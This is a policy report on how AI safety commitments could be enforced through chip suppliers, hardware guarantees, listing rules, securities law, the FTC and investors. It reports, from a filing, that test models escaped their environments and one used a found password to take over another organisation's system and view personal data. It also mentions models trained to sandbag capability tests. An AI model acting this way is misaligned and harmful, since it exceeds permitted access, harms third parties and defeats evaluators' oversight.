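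Nvidia makes a similar argument about China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Nvidia and AMD warned that tighter export controls could speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry. In May 2025 Huang claimed that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. He wanted the controls lifted, and part of the fall reflects the ban on selling his best chips there. Still, Chinese buyers turned to domestic suppliers when the law kept every American company from selling them its best chips. A developer refused by Nvidia alone would have much better alternatives, because other American companies could still sell it theirs.

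#### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Nvidia has invested in most of the developers it might have to punish. It agreed in November 2025 to put up to $10 billion into Anthropic, joined a funding round for xAI in January 2026, and agreed that February to put $30 billion into OpenAI. Like Amazon, it would lose money if a public penalty lowered the value of these companies. The investments also help the developers pay for computing power, much of which runs on Nvidia chips, so refusing to sell to them would undermine Nvidia's own sales strategy.

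If Nvidia enforced safety commitments, developers would have less reason to suspect it than Google or Microsoft of inventing a complaint to help its own AI models. Nvidia releases models, called Nemotron, but makes nearly all its money from hardware.

#### TSMC

TSMC could do more damage than any other supplier, but it has no good way to target a single developer. When it makes Nvidia's chips, it can't tell whether they will go to OpenAI or to a weather service. TSMC could punish OpenAI only by refusing to make OpenAI's own chip, or by restricting Nvidia and harming all of Nvidia's other customers.

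TSMC has cut off a customer before. In 2024 a Canadian research firm took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and found a chip made by TSMC. The chip matched one TSMC had made for another Chinese company, Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC had made the chip without discovering where it would end up, and it acted after outsiders found a possible violation of US law.

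### Guarantees built into the hardware

Some researchers want to change the chip so that its supplier doesn't need to monitor anyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure, and could read all data going in and out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests making the processor a separate small chip or part of another one. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and, if the designers chose, destroy the AI chip.

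The guarantee processor has two uses. It can prove facts about the chip's work, and it can block work that breaks a rule.

The chip signs a kind of receipt for each job. By combining the receipts from thousands of chips, a developer could show that it trained a model with fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the method. It could also prove that no forbidden training run took place in a data centre in a given month, by showing that the receipts account for everything the data centre could have computed in that time and that none belongs to such a run. The audited compute logs proposed by Dean and Larsen have much the same aim, but they require the auditor to trust records that the company wrote itself.

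The guarantee processor could also stop the chip from running without a current licence from some authority. Petrie and colleagues explain that the licence has to expire on its own, because an owner who controls the chip's connection could intercept any command to stop.

#### How a developer could bind itself

Petrie and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which nobody outside the company has power over the chips. The developer sets a rule for itself and gives up the ability to cancel it for a fixed time. It might work like this:

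1. The developer writes its promise as a rule that a chip can check. For example, no training run may go above 5 × 10^26 operations unless the model takes an agreed automated test at regular intervals.
2. It loads the rule onto its chips for one year. Until then nobody can remove it, including the developer.
3. The chips produce signed proof that the rule is in force, which rivals, customers or an auditor can check.
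4. If a training run is about to break the rule, the guarantee processors block it.
5. Some months before the year ends, the developer renews the rule. If it doesn't, everyone else has time to react.

A fixed-term rule loaded onto chips would stay in force even if the developer rewrote its promise. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it only had to publish a new document. If it had loaded a one-year rule onto its chips in autumn 2025, the rule would have stayed in force until autumn 2026.

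It might also help with Kaplan's complaint that one company can't hold back while its rivals race ahead. Petrie and colleagues suggest that competitors take turns, each binding a small part of its chips after checking what the other has done. If one stopped halfway, the other would have bound only slightly more of its computing power than its rival had.

Many safety promises can't become rules of this kind. A chip can count operations or confirm that a test ran, but it can't determine whether a safeguard is "adequate". Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, and they call preventing this a very difficult open problem. A chip also can't detect what people do with its output; for example, a search for security flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

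#### When the developer has other chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that equipping only some data centres to block forbidden work usually adds little beyond equipping them to prove what work they did. A developer willing to break a rule openly would do the forbidden work on ordinary chips.

A developer could train a frontier model with relatively few ordinary chips. If it had a million chips and 90% of them carried the device, the other 100,000 could still do enough computation within a month to pass California's threshold for a frontier model.

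Aarne and Petrie see two exceptions. First, a time-limited commitment still gives others some confidence about the near future, at least on the chips it covers. Second, the device could keep a model's weights from leaving a set of approved chips, so that a developer or thief with access to other chips couldn't use them to run the model without its safeguards.

Chips that only provide proof have a different weakness, which is that they can't stop a violation or force a developer to share that proof. Someone has to punish a developer that refuses. Aarne and Petrie mention blocking further chip sales as one penalty, but that would depend on Nvidia, which has reasons not to refuse a large customer.

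#### What exists so far

| Technology | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on AI chips | Proves a chip's identity and hides its data from the operator | On sale |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | Reports which chips a customer has and roughly where they are | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Private model tests on sealed hardware | Gives a test result without revealing the model or the questions | Prototype |
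| Tamper-detecting power and network meters added to existing machines | Shows patterns of use, but not what the chip computes | Proposed |
| Guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Proves detailed facts about the work, or blocks it | Proposed |
| Binding commitments and expiring licences | Limit what the owner can do with its chips | Proposed |

Experts disagree about how long the proposed items would take to build. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates for a version rival states could trust ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A version that only had to satisfy companies and their auditors could be less secure, which might make it cheaper and quicker to build. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of their design is feasible but expect a very secure one to take several years.

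Nvidia has argued strongly against remote control of chips. In August 2025 it wrote that kill switches and backdoors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", as BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) reports. Petrie and colleagues answer part of this objection, since anyone could inspect their design and nobody could trigger its tamper response remotely. But they concede that requiring a licence for all use would amount to a remote off-switch. If Nvidia issued the licences, it could shut down almost any customer, and so could a hacker or government that got control of Nvidia's keys.

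### Checking where a chip is

Location is the only fact about sold chips that Nvidia has begun to verify on a large scale. In the usual method, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with a coded proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay.

The method works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, would take at least 37 milliseconds. A smuggler who delayed the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it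 could have a different machine in Malaysia answer for a chip in China.

Nvidia's location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence, started as an optional tool for customers who wanted to monitor their own chips. It estimates where a chip is from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

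The 100,000 chips covered are fewer than half the number in Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents. Nvidia hasn't announced what happens to a customer that refuses, as TechRadar reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### Chip-security bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, would require location checks on exported chips. It would also require chipmakers to report credible signs that their products had been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

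The industry's objections are hard to assess. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays Foster's account from MIT Technology Review, adds that the bill would allow chips to be located but not disabled. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting, much like the expiring licences that Petrie and colleagues describe.

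By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two related measures. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. None of the three deals with AI developers' safety promises. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had commented on the drafts without endorsing them. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill, but Congress had not passed the bill when Huang testified on 3 December.

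### What export controls prove

Export controls show that chips can be withheld from a determined buyer for years, and how much the state has to do to withhold them. American law binds both Nvidia and AMD, so a buyer refused by one can't turn to the other, and prosecutors can charge smugglers with crimes. Even so, a *Financial Times* investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China within three months.

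The state can also relax its restrictions. After months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by May 2026, but none had been shipped.

Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, comes closest to a private company refusing to sell. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* describes the case, based on testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. US officials suspected Megaspeed of sending chips to China. Nvidia's staff visited its sites in Malaysia and found no evidence of this, but some of the equipment was still in boxes. When Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let them look inside, Nvidia's top lawyer stopped sales. Huang says Nvidia still has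 no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and Megaspeed says it obeys export law.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that the government didn't ban American companies from selling to Megaspeed without a licence until November 2026, 17 months later. A supplier can act before the state does, and without proving a violation, because it can treat a blocked inspection as reason enough to stop selling. The same approach would suit AI safety commitments. Nvidia couldn't judge whether a developer's tests were adequate, but if the developer turned away its own auditor, Nvidia could easily refuse to sell to it.

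Nvidia's motives in the Megaspeed case wouldn't carry over to voluntary commitments, though. A senator told Huang that investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records the month before it stopped sales. Nvidia could have faced prosecution if it had knowingly sold to a smuggler, but it doesn't face that risk when it supplies a developer that skips a voluntary test.

Nvidia has also placed conditions on whom its customers may serve. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia warned specialist AI clouds to limit their Chinese clients to 49%. It could in principle tell them not to rent chips to developers without a safety audit. But so far it has imposed such conditions under legal or congressional pressure. The warning came as the government was tightening its rules on remote access to chips, and Nvidia announced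 its location checks three days before Huang faced the Senate.

### What the Accord asks of Nvidia

Nvidia's signature on the White House Accord covers only its work as a developer of AI models such as Nemotron, not its chip sales. Selling chips to a developer that had broken every promise in the Accord would therefore not violate it.

Nvidia could still help the auditors of Meta and xAI, which have their own data centres that no cloud company can observe. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has supplied, and Fleet Intelligence could confirm how many are running and where. An auditor could compare that total with the company's records and ask about any chips missing from them. The developer would have to agree, and the count would not include Google's own chips or provide any information about a developer's safety tests.

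## How stock exchanges and disclosure rules enforce voluntary codes

Most large American AI developers are now publicly listed or belong to a company that is. Listed companies must regularly publish statements about their governance. If a statement is false, regulators can fine the company and investors can sue it. British regulators have relied on this for more than thirty years to support a voluntary code for boards of directors.

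### An optional code and a compulsory statement

The British system began with the Cadbury Report of 1992, which set out a code of best practice for boards. Companies had to state whether they followed it and give reasons where they didn't. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, a *Financial Times* journalist named this approach "comply or explain", and more than 50 countries have since imitated the code.

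The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditing and corporate governance, now writes the UK Corporate Governance Code. Companies can choose whether to follow the code, but the listing rules written by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates markets, require them to publish a statement on whether they do.

The FRC's *Improving the Quality of Comply or Explain Reporting* quotes the rule that a company must say whether it complied with every relevant provision throughout the year. If it didn't, it must name the provisions it departed from, say for how long, and give its reasons.

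The code says, for example, that a chief executive should not go on to chair the same company. A company that appoints its founding chief executive as chair anyway breaks no rule, as long as it discloses this and explains why. The FRC's guide, revised in March 2026, includes a model explanation for this provision. Broadly, the FRC wants a company to describe the background, justify its choice, deal with any risks and say when it expects to comply.

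If a company leaves out the statement or makes a false one, it breaks the listing rules and the FCA can penalise it. A vague explanation, such as "the board considers this arrangement appropriate", usually draws no penalty, because no rule sets a standard for the reasons a company gives. Only shareholders can then object, by questioning the directors or voting against them.

### What companies did under the code

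*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose over those years, but companies that departed from it often gave shareholders standard explanations that could have applied to almost any company.

Investors may accept a poor explanation for departing from a code if they are making money. *Comply or Explain* (MacNeil and Li, 2006) studied "serial non-compliers", companies with a long record of departing from the code, and examined how far a strong share price served to justify this. It concluded that investors tolerated departures by companies that performed well. MacNeil and Li chose the companies for their bad records, so the results are weak evidence about typical companies. Other researchers have called their reading of the explanations unsystematic and pointed to companies that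 gave good reasons. Even so, the finding is a bad sign for AI safety, because skipping a test can get a product to market sooner and raise the share price until something goes wrong.

Company boards changed under the code. In 1992, one person was commonly both chairman and chief executive of a British company. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) notes that this had changed, and that fully independent audit committees had become normal well before European law required even one independent member. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports that by 2014, 94% of companies complied with all of the code's provisions or all but one or two. It is unclear how much of this the code caused, because large investors wanted many of the same changes.

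These compliance figures also depend on companies reporting honestly. HSF Kramer's *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, a law firm's summary, mentions concerns that some companies claim full compliance despite having departed from a provision, and that some investors prefer full compliance to an approach that suits the company. The investors' preference may encourage the false claims, because a company that explains a departure then looks worse than one that hides it.

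### Whether exchanges check and punish

The London Stock Exchange used to enforce Britain's listing rules itself. In 2000 the government gave the job to a public regulator, as the exchange was becoming a for-profit company that would have had to police its own customers.

Singapore's exchange kept this role. An article from the Singapore Institute of Directors describes the exchange's plan to use new powers, including fines and denial of market access, against companies that failed to comply or explain properly. The exchange also hired the accounting firm KPMG to check the annual reports of more than 550 companies, and offered to work individually with those that fell short. Some observers complained that this made a voluntary code compulsory. Checking annual reports can find missing or empty explanations across a whole market at fairly low cost, but it can't show that a well-written statement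 is false.

Nasdaq has also tried comply or explain. In 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a Nasdaq rule that asked companies to have a minimum number of women and minority directors or explain why they didn't. Nasdaq said it would check that companies gave an explanation but would not judge its merits. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because it had too little to do with the purposes of the securities laws. An AI safety rule might do better, since a hidden danger in a company's main product could cost investors a lot of money, but opponents would make the same argument against it.

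Public penalties for weak governance explanations appear rare. The FCA's better-known cases against listed companies are about misleading financial information. In 2022, for example, it censured the construction company Carillion and said it would have imposed a £37.9 million fine if the company hadn't already collapsed.

An exchange's harshest penalty is to remove a company's shares from trading, but this mainly hurts the shareholders the rules are supposed to protect. The exchange would also lose a valuable customer. Annual listing fees are small for a company of Anthropic's size, but exchanges also earn money from trading, data and stock indexes. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. If Nasdaq imposed demanding safety rules, the next large developer could list on the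 New York Stock Exchange instead. An SEC rule would cover both exchanges and remove this problem within the United States.

Exchanges also make exceptions to their existing governance rules. US exchanges let a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes, do without a mostly independent board if it discloses this. Anthropic qualifies because its seven co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the vote.

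### A comply-or-explain statement for AI safety

A comply-or-explain rule for AI would require each listed developer to report on its safety framework every year. The statement could contain:

1. **The text.** The version of the framework in force, and the old and new wording of every commitment that changed during the year.
2. **The models.** Every frontier model that the company trained, released or used internally, and the reason for treating any of them as outside the framework.
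3. **Compliance.** Each commitment, marked as kept all year or not, with the dates of any departure.
4. **Explanations.** For each departure, the reason, the added risk, what the company did instead and when it will comply.
5. **Outside review.** Who checked the statement, and what the company didn't let them see.
6. **Approval.** The board committee that approved the statement.

The second item would have made xAI explain in a formal filing why its limit on dishonesty didn't apply to Grok Code Fast 1.

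Suppose a developer released a model 19 days before it finished a promised test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. In a useful explanation, the developer would give the release date, the date the test finished, the test result and the name of the person who approved the early release, rather than only state that its board was satisfied with its testing. It would also admit that a contractor had delivered the test questions late and describe how it blocked dangerous biology questions in the meantime.

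Some of the material for a comply-or-explain statement already exists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has sections on the timing, publication and external review of its risk reports, and a log of changes since 2023. Anthropic (2026) also describes on a separate web page how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. That phrase covers both finished and unfinished work, which a comply-or-explain statement would have to separate.

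British companies can't change the governance code they report against, but AI developers write their own safety frameworks. A developer that expected to miss a commitment could delete it first and then truthfully report full compliance. Requiring developers to list every change would expose this but not prevent it. A shared code would prevent it. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, has the expertise to write one, but its members are the companies that the code would cover.

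#### Which developers it would reach

| Developer | How a listing rule would apply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Directly, since November 2026 |
| Meta | Directly |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Directly, for their own models |
| Google DeepMind | Through its parent, Alphabet |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Through SpaceX, listed in June 2026 |
| Zhipu | Directly, in Hong Kong, since January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Not until it lists |

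A parent company might say very little about an AI subsidiary that produces a small part of its income, so the rule would need to require a separate statement for each frontier developer in the group. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI would not bring OpenAI under the rule, since OpenAI is not its subsidiary and Microsoft would report only on its own models.

### What the share offerings have disclosed

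SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, began trading on 12 June 2026, five months before Anthropic. The offer price of $135 valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. SpaceX's investors can now hold it liable for false statements about Grok's safety.

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement, the disclosure document a company files before selling shares. It published the document on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion.

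Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing is about risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warnings that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might "resist shutdown". The company also says it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee its safeguards are adequate, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the filing's warning that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

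The filing also revealed things that no cloud company or auditor had made public. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft of its weights. The filing also gave new details of failed cybersecurity tests. Four models had got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed somebody's personal data. This happened because a test environment that should have been offline was connected to the internet. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to escape human oversight.

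Anthropic's filing is more cautious about safety promises than its chief executive, Dario Amodei. thezvi reads the filing as keeping Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, while making any wider slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised "unequivocally" that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and that neither business nor political pressure would change this, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two statements are compatible because Amodei left it to Anthropic to decide when it is confident, but they would give an investor different impressions of whether Anthropic would slow down alone.

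OpenAI filed for an offering in June and planned to list in 2026, but now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Until its prospectus is public, outsiders can't check how OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework to investors. In November Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the industry faced crucial safety decisions and that some things were easier to manage in a private company (Notizie.it's *OpenAI, Altman*). He has a point, since a private company can delay a model without explaining a weak quarter to the stock market. But it can also keep quiet about failures that a listed company would have to disclose.

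### When a broken promise becomes a false statement

Securities law forbids a company to mislead investors, but doesn't require it to keep its promises. "We will test every model" is a promise. If the company later writes in a filing "we test every model before release", it is stating a fact, and the statement is false if the company has skipped one. The table shows how American courts tend to treat different kinds of statement.

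| Statement | When it could be misleading |
|---|---|
| "Safety is our highest priority" | Hardly ever, because it is too vague to prove false |
| "We test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before release" | If the company released one without the test |
| "We will pause if a model crosses this threshold" | If the company had already decided not to pause |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | If the company didn't believe it, or left out facts that seriously undermined it |
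| "Our models could escape from a test environment" | If one already had |

The last row comes from a 2021 ruling against Alphabet. The company had warned that security problems could harm its business but had not revealed a flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network. The appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, allowed investors to sue. A company in Anthropic's position therefore has good reason to describe real escapes when it warns about possible ones.

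Two investor lawsuits show why precise promises are easier to enforce. After a 2010 explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people, investors sued over the company's claims about its safety record, which included published injury rates. Massey's new owner paid $265 million to settle. Investors in Hewlett-Packard sued over the company's ethics code, which its chief executive had broken, but they lost. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that such a code expresses a company's hopes and doesn't claim that everyone follows it. An AI company could defend much of a typical safety framework in the same way.

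The SEC can also bring charges itself. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two crashes. Boeing didn't admit or deny the findings.

#### How much investors could claim

Buyers can sue over a false statement in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can claim, at most, the difference between the offer price and the value of the shares when they sue. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If a scandal drove the price down to $63, the most that these buyers could claim would be

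980 million × ($83 − $63) = $19.6 billion

This is far more than the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53. Lawyers who work for a share of the settlement would also have an incentive to enforce that most cloud companies lack. But the claim depends on the share price. If the stock fell from its opening price of $111.50 to $90, some investors would lose a lot of money and recover nothing under this rule. A skipped test that nobody notices, or that investors don't care about, wouldn't give them a claim either.

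The Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case about the software company Slack, that investors who bought on the open market must also show that their shares came from the registered offering. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so a later buyer may be unable to tell whether a share came from the offering. Investors can also sue over later statements, such as an annual report, but then they must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that the truth coming out caused their loss.

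#### Materiality and cautious wording

A false statement matters legally only if it is material, which means a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If an event may never happen, courts weigh its probability against its size. If skipping a test added a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would wipe out a $1.5 trillion company, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion, which many investors would want to know about. In court, though, investors would need evidence for that probability, and experts would probably disagree widely about it.

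The law also protects forecasts and plans if the company adds meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the main version of this protection, but courts apply a similar rule. Anthropic disclosed more than 90 pages of risks, which will help it argue that it warned investors about nearly everything. Before Anthropic filed, The State of AI, a commentary site, wrote that describing the danger in the terms the company's own staff use would give opponents a document to quote in court, but that those same staff could contradict the company if it played the danger down.

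Even when a claim succeeds, the money goes to investors, not to the people harmed by a model. If the company itself pays, its current shareholders bear the cost, and some of them may also be claimants.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive statements by both listed companies and private ones such as OpenAI. It must show that a statement would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

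The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has for decades enforced voluntary promises by treating broken ones as deception. The United States has no general privacy law, but many companies published privacy policies, and the FTC held them to those policies. In January 2014 it settled with 12 companies that had kept claiming to belong to a voluntary US-EU data protection programme after their certifications lapsed.

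The FTC is now investigating AI developers. In October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each about 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Investigators could use the marketing materials and incident records to compare what the companies told customers with what the companies knew. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its filing, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC uses such demands to collect evidence, and they don't mean it has found a violation.

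The FTC might struggle to show that a safety promise mattered to consumers. Someone who uses Claude to write emails may never have heard of a promise to test for biological weapons. The FTC would have a stronger case with a bank that chose Claude for its safety record. The penalty for a first deceptive statement is also usually mild. The FTC normally can't fine the company, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for consumers. It typically obtains an order that forbids further deception and requires regular checks. Breaking that order can be very expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy order.

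A government could also use this power selectively. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its views on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to support this warning, although people at other AI companies received similar demands. Deception law is easiest to use against the developers that have promised the most, so an administration that disliked a company's safety policies could search those policies for broken promises.

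Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions another route, a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy organisations accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. The claim concerns the models themselves, so the coalition doesn't need to show that a developer broke a promise.

The most specific rule is California's SB 53, which prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It covers privately held companies, and the state's attorney general doesn't have to show that an investor lost money or that a consumer relied on the statement. Developers can't avoid the rule by publishing no framework, because SB 53 requires one, but they can promise less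 in it.

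## What investors, lenders and insurers can demand

Even if an AI developer has made no false statement, investors can set conditions before they invest, raise concerns in private, put proposals to a vote, oppose directors, sell their shares or sue the board. Lenders and insurers have fewer options, but they can ask for evidence before they sign a contract.

### Conditions before investing

An investor usually has the most influence before handing over the money. In 2025 SoftBank reportedly made $22.5 billion for OpenAI conditional on the company completing its restructuring (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A similar contract could cover safety, for example by having the investor pay in instalments and release each one only when the developer produced an auditor's certificate like the one proposed for compute providers.

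Investors can set conditions if the developer needs their money and can't get it elsewhere on easier terms. Few investors could have pressured Anthropic much in autumn 2026, when it had $131.8 billion in hand. But The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases. If its revenue grows too slowly to cover them, it will have to raise more money, and new investors could then ask for conditions.

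People who buy shares in a public offering can't negotiate terms like these. The technology companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately at the same time were in a better position to negotiate. They included Nvidia, TSMC, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet and Microsoft. None is known to have asked for a safety condition, and all six sell things that AI developers need more of as they grow.

### Private engagement

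A large shareholder can ask to meet a company's managers or directors. To raise a broken safety promise, it would need the text of the promise and some sign of a breach, such as the company releasing a model before publishing the promised test results. The company may refuse to say more. American rules also stop listed companies from giving important information to selected investors unless those investors agree to keep it confidential, and investors who agree can't warn anyone else.

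*Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) is the best-known study of such meetings. It uses the private records of one large institutional investor that pressed American companies on environmental, social and governance issues from 1999 to 2009. The records cover 2,152 sequences of contacts with 613 companies. A sequence counted as a success if the company made the change the investor wanted.

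Karakaş's summary, *Active Ownership* (2015), reports that 18% of the sequences succeeded, including 24% of those on corporate governance and 13% of those on environmental and social issues. Success took nearly a year and a half on average, with a median of one year. It was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and when other investors or interested groups joined in.

In the year after the first contact, the companies' shares did 2.3% better than those of companies of similar size. They did 7.1% better where the investor succeeded, and showed no significant reaction where it failed. Engagement didn't seem to cost shareholders money. But the investor chose which companies to approach, and those that agreed may have been about to improve anyway.

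The results provide little evidence about AI safety, because the study covered one investor and ended before any company had made a promise about frontier models. A climate policy may pay for itself through lower energy bills or more loyal customers, whereas pausing a model for six months could lose sales to a competitor. A developer may also have released several more models before a typical engagement succeeds.

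### Shareholder proposals

A shareholder proposal is a request that an investor puts on the ballot at a company's annual meeting. In the United States it is usually advisory, so the board can ignore it even if it passes. The investor needs only public information, but must persuade other shareholders who may know nothing about the subject.

*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that investors submitted about 789 shareholder proposals in 2026, down from 951 in 2025, and that only about 7% of those that reached a vote won a majority. No environmental proposal won a majority in either year.

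The SEC's staff also largely stopped reviewing companies' reasons for leaving shareholder proposals off the ballot. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote.

The table shows some of the main AI-related proposals at the four largest listed companies that develop frontier models or hold major stakes in companies that do. The years are those of the meetings.

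| Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Report on misinformation made with generative AI | Alphabet about 18%, Meta about 17% (2024) |
| Report on the risks of improper use of outside data in AI | Microsoft about 36% (2024); Alphabet 12.4% (2025) and 12.3% (2026); Meta 9.9% (2025) and 10.2% (2026) |
| Report on meeting climate commitments despite AI's energy use | Amazon 20.1% (2025) and 18.4% (2026); Alphabet 7.4% and Meta 6.9% (2026) |
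| Report on how well the company prevents customers from using its technology to violate human rights | Microsoft about a quarter (2025) |
| Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the board's audit committee | Alphabet 3.7% (2026) |
| Advisory council on AI for workers | Amazon 0.001% (2026) |

Amazon shareholders rejected a call for stronger board oversight of AI-related human-rights risks at the company's 2025 meeting, GeekWire reported. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026.

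None of the requests in the table concerned frontier safety, such as testing whether a model helps with biological weapons or setting conditions for pausing a model. The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee perhaps came closest, because it would have made particular directors responsible for AI. Supporters of such a change argued in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* that it would assure shareholders that the board oversaw material risks. The proposal received very few votes. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution.

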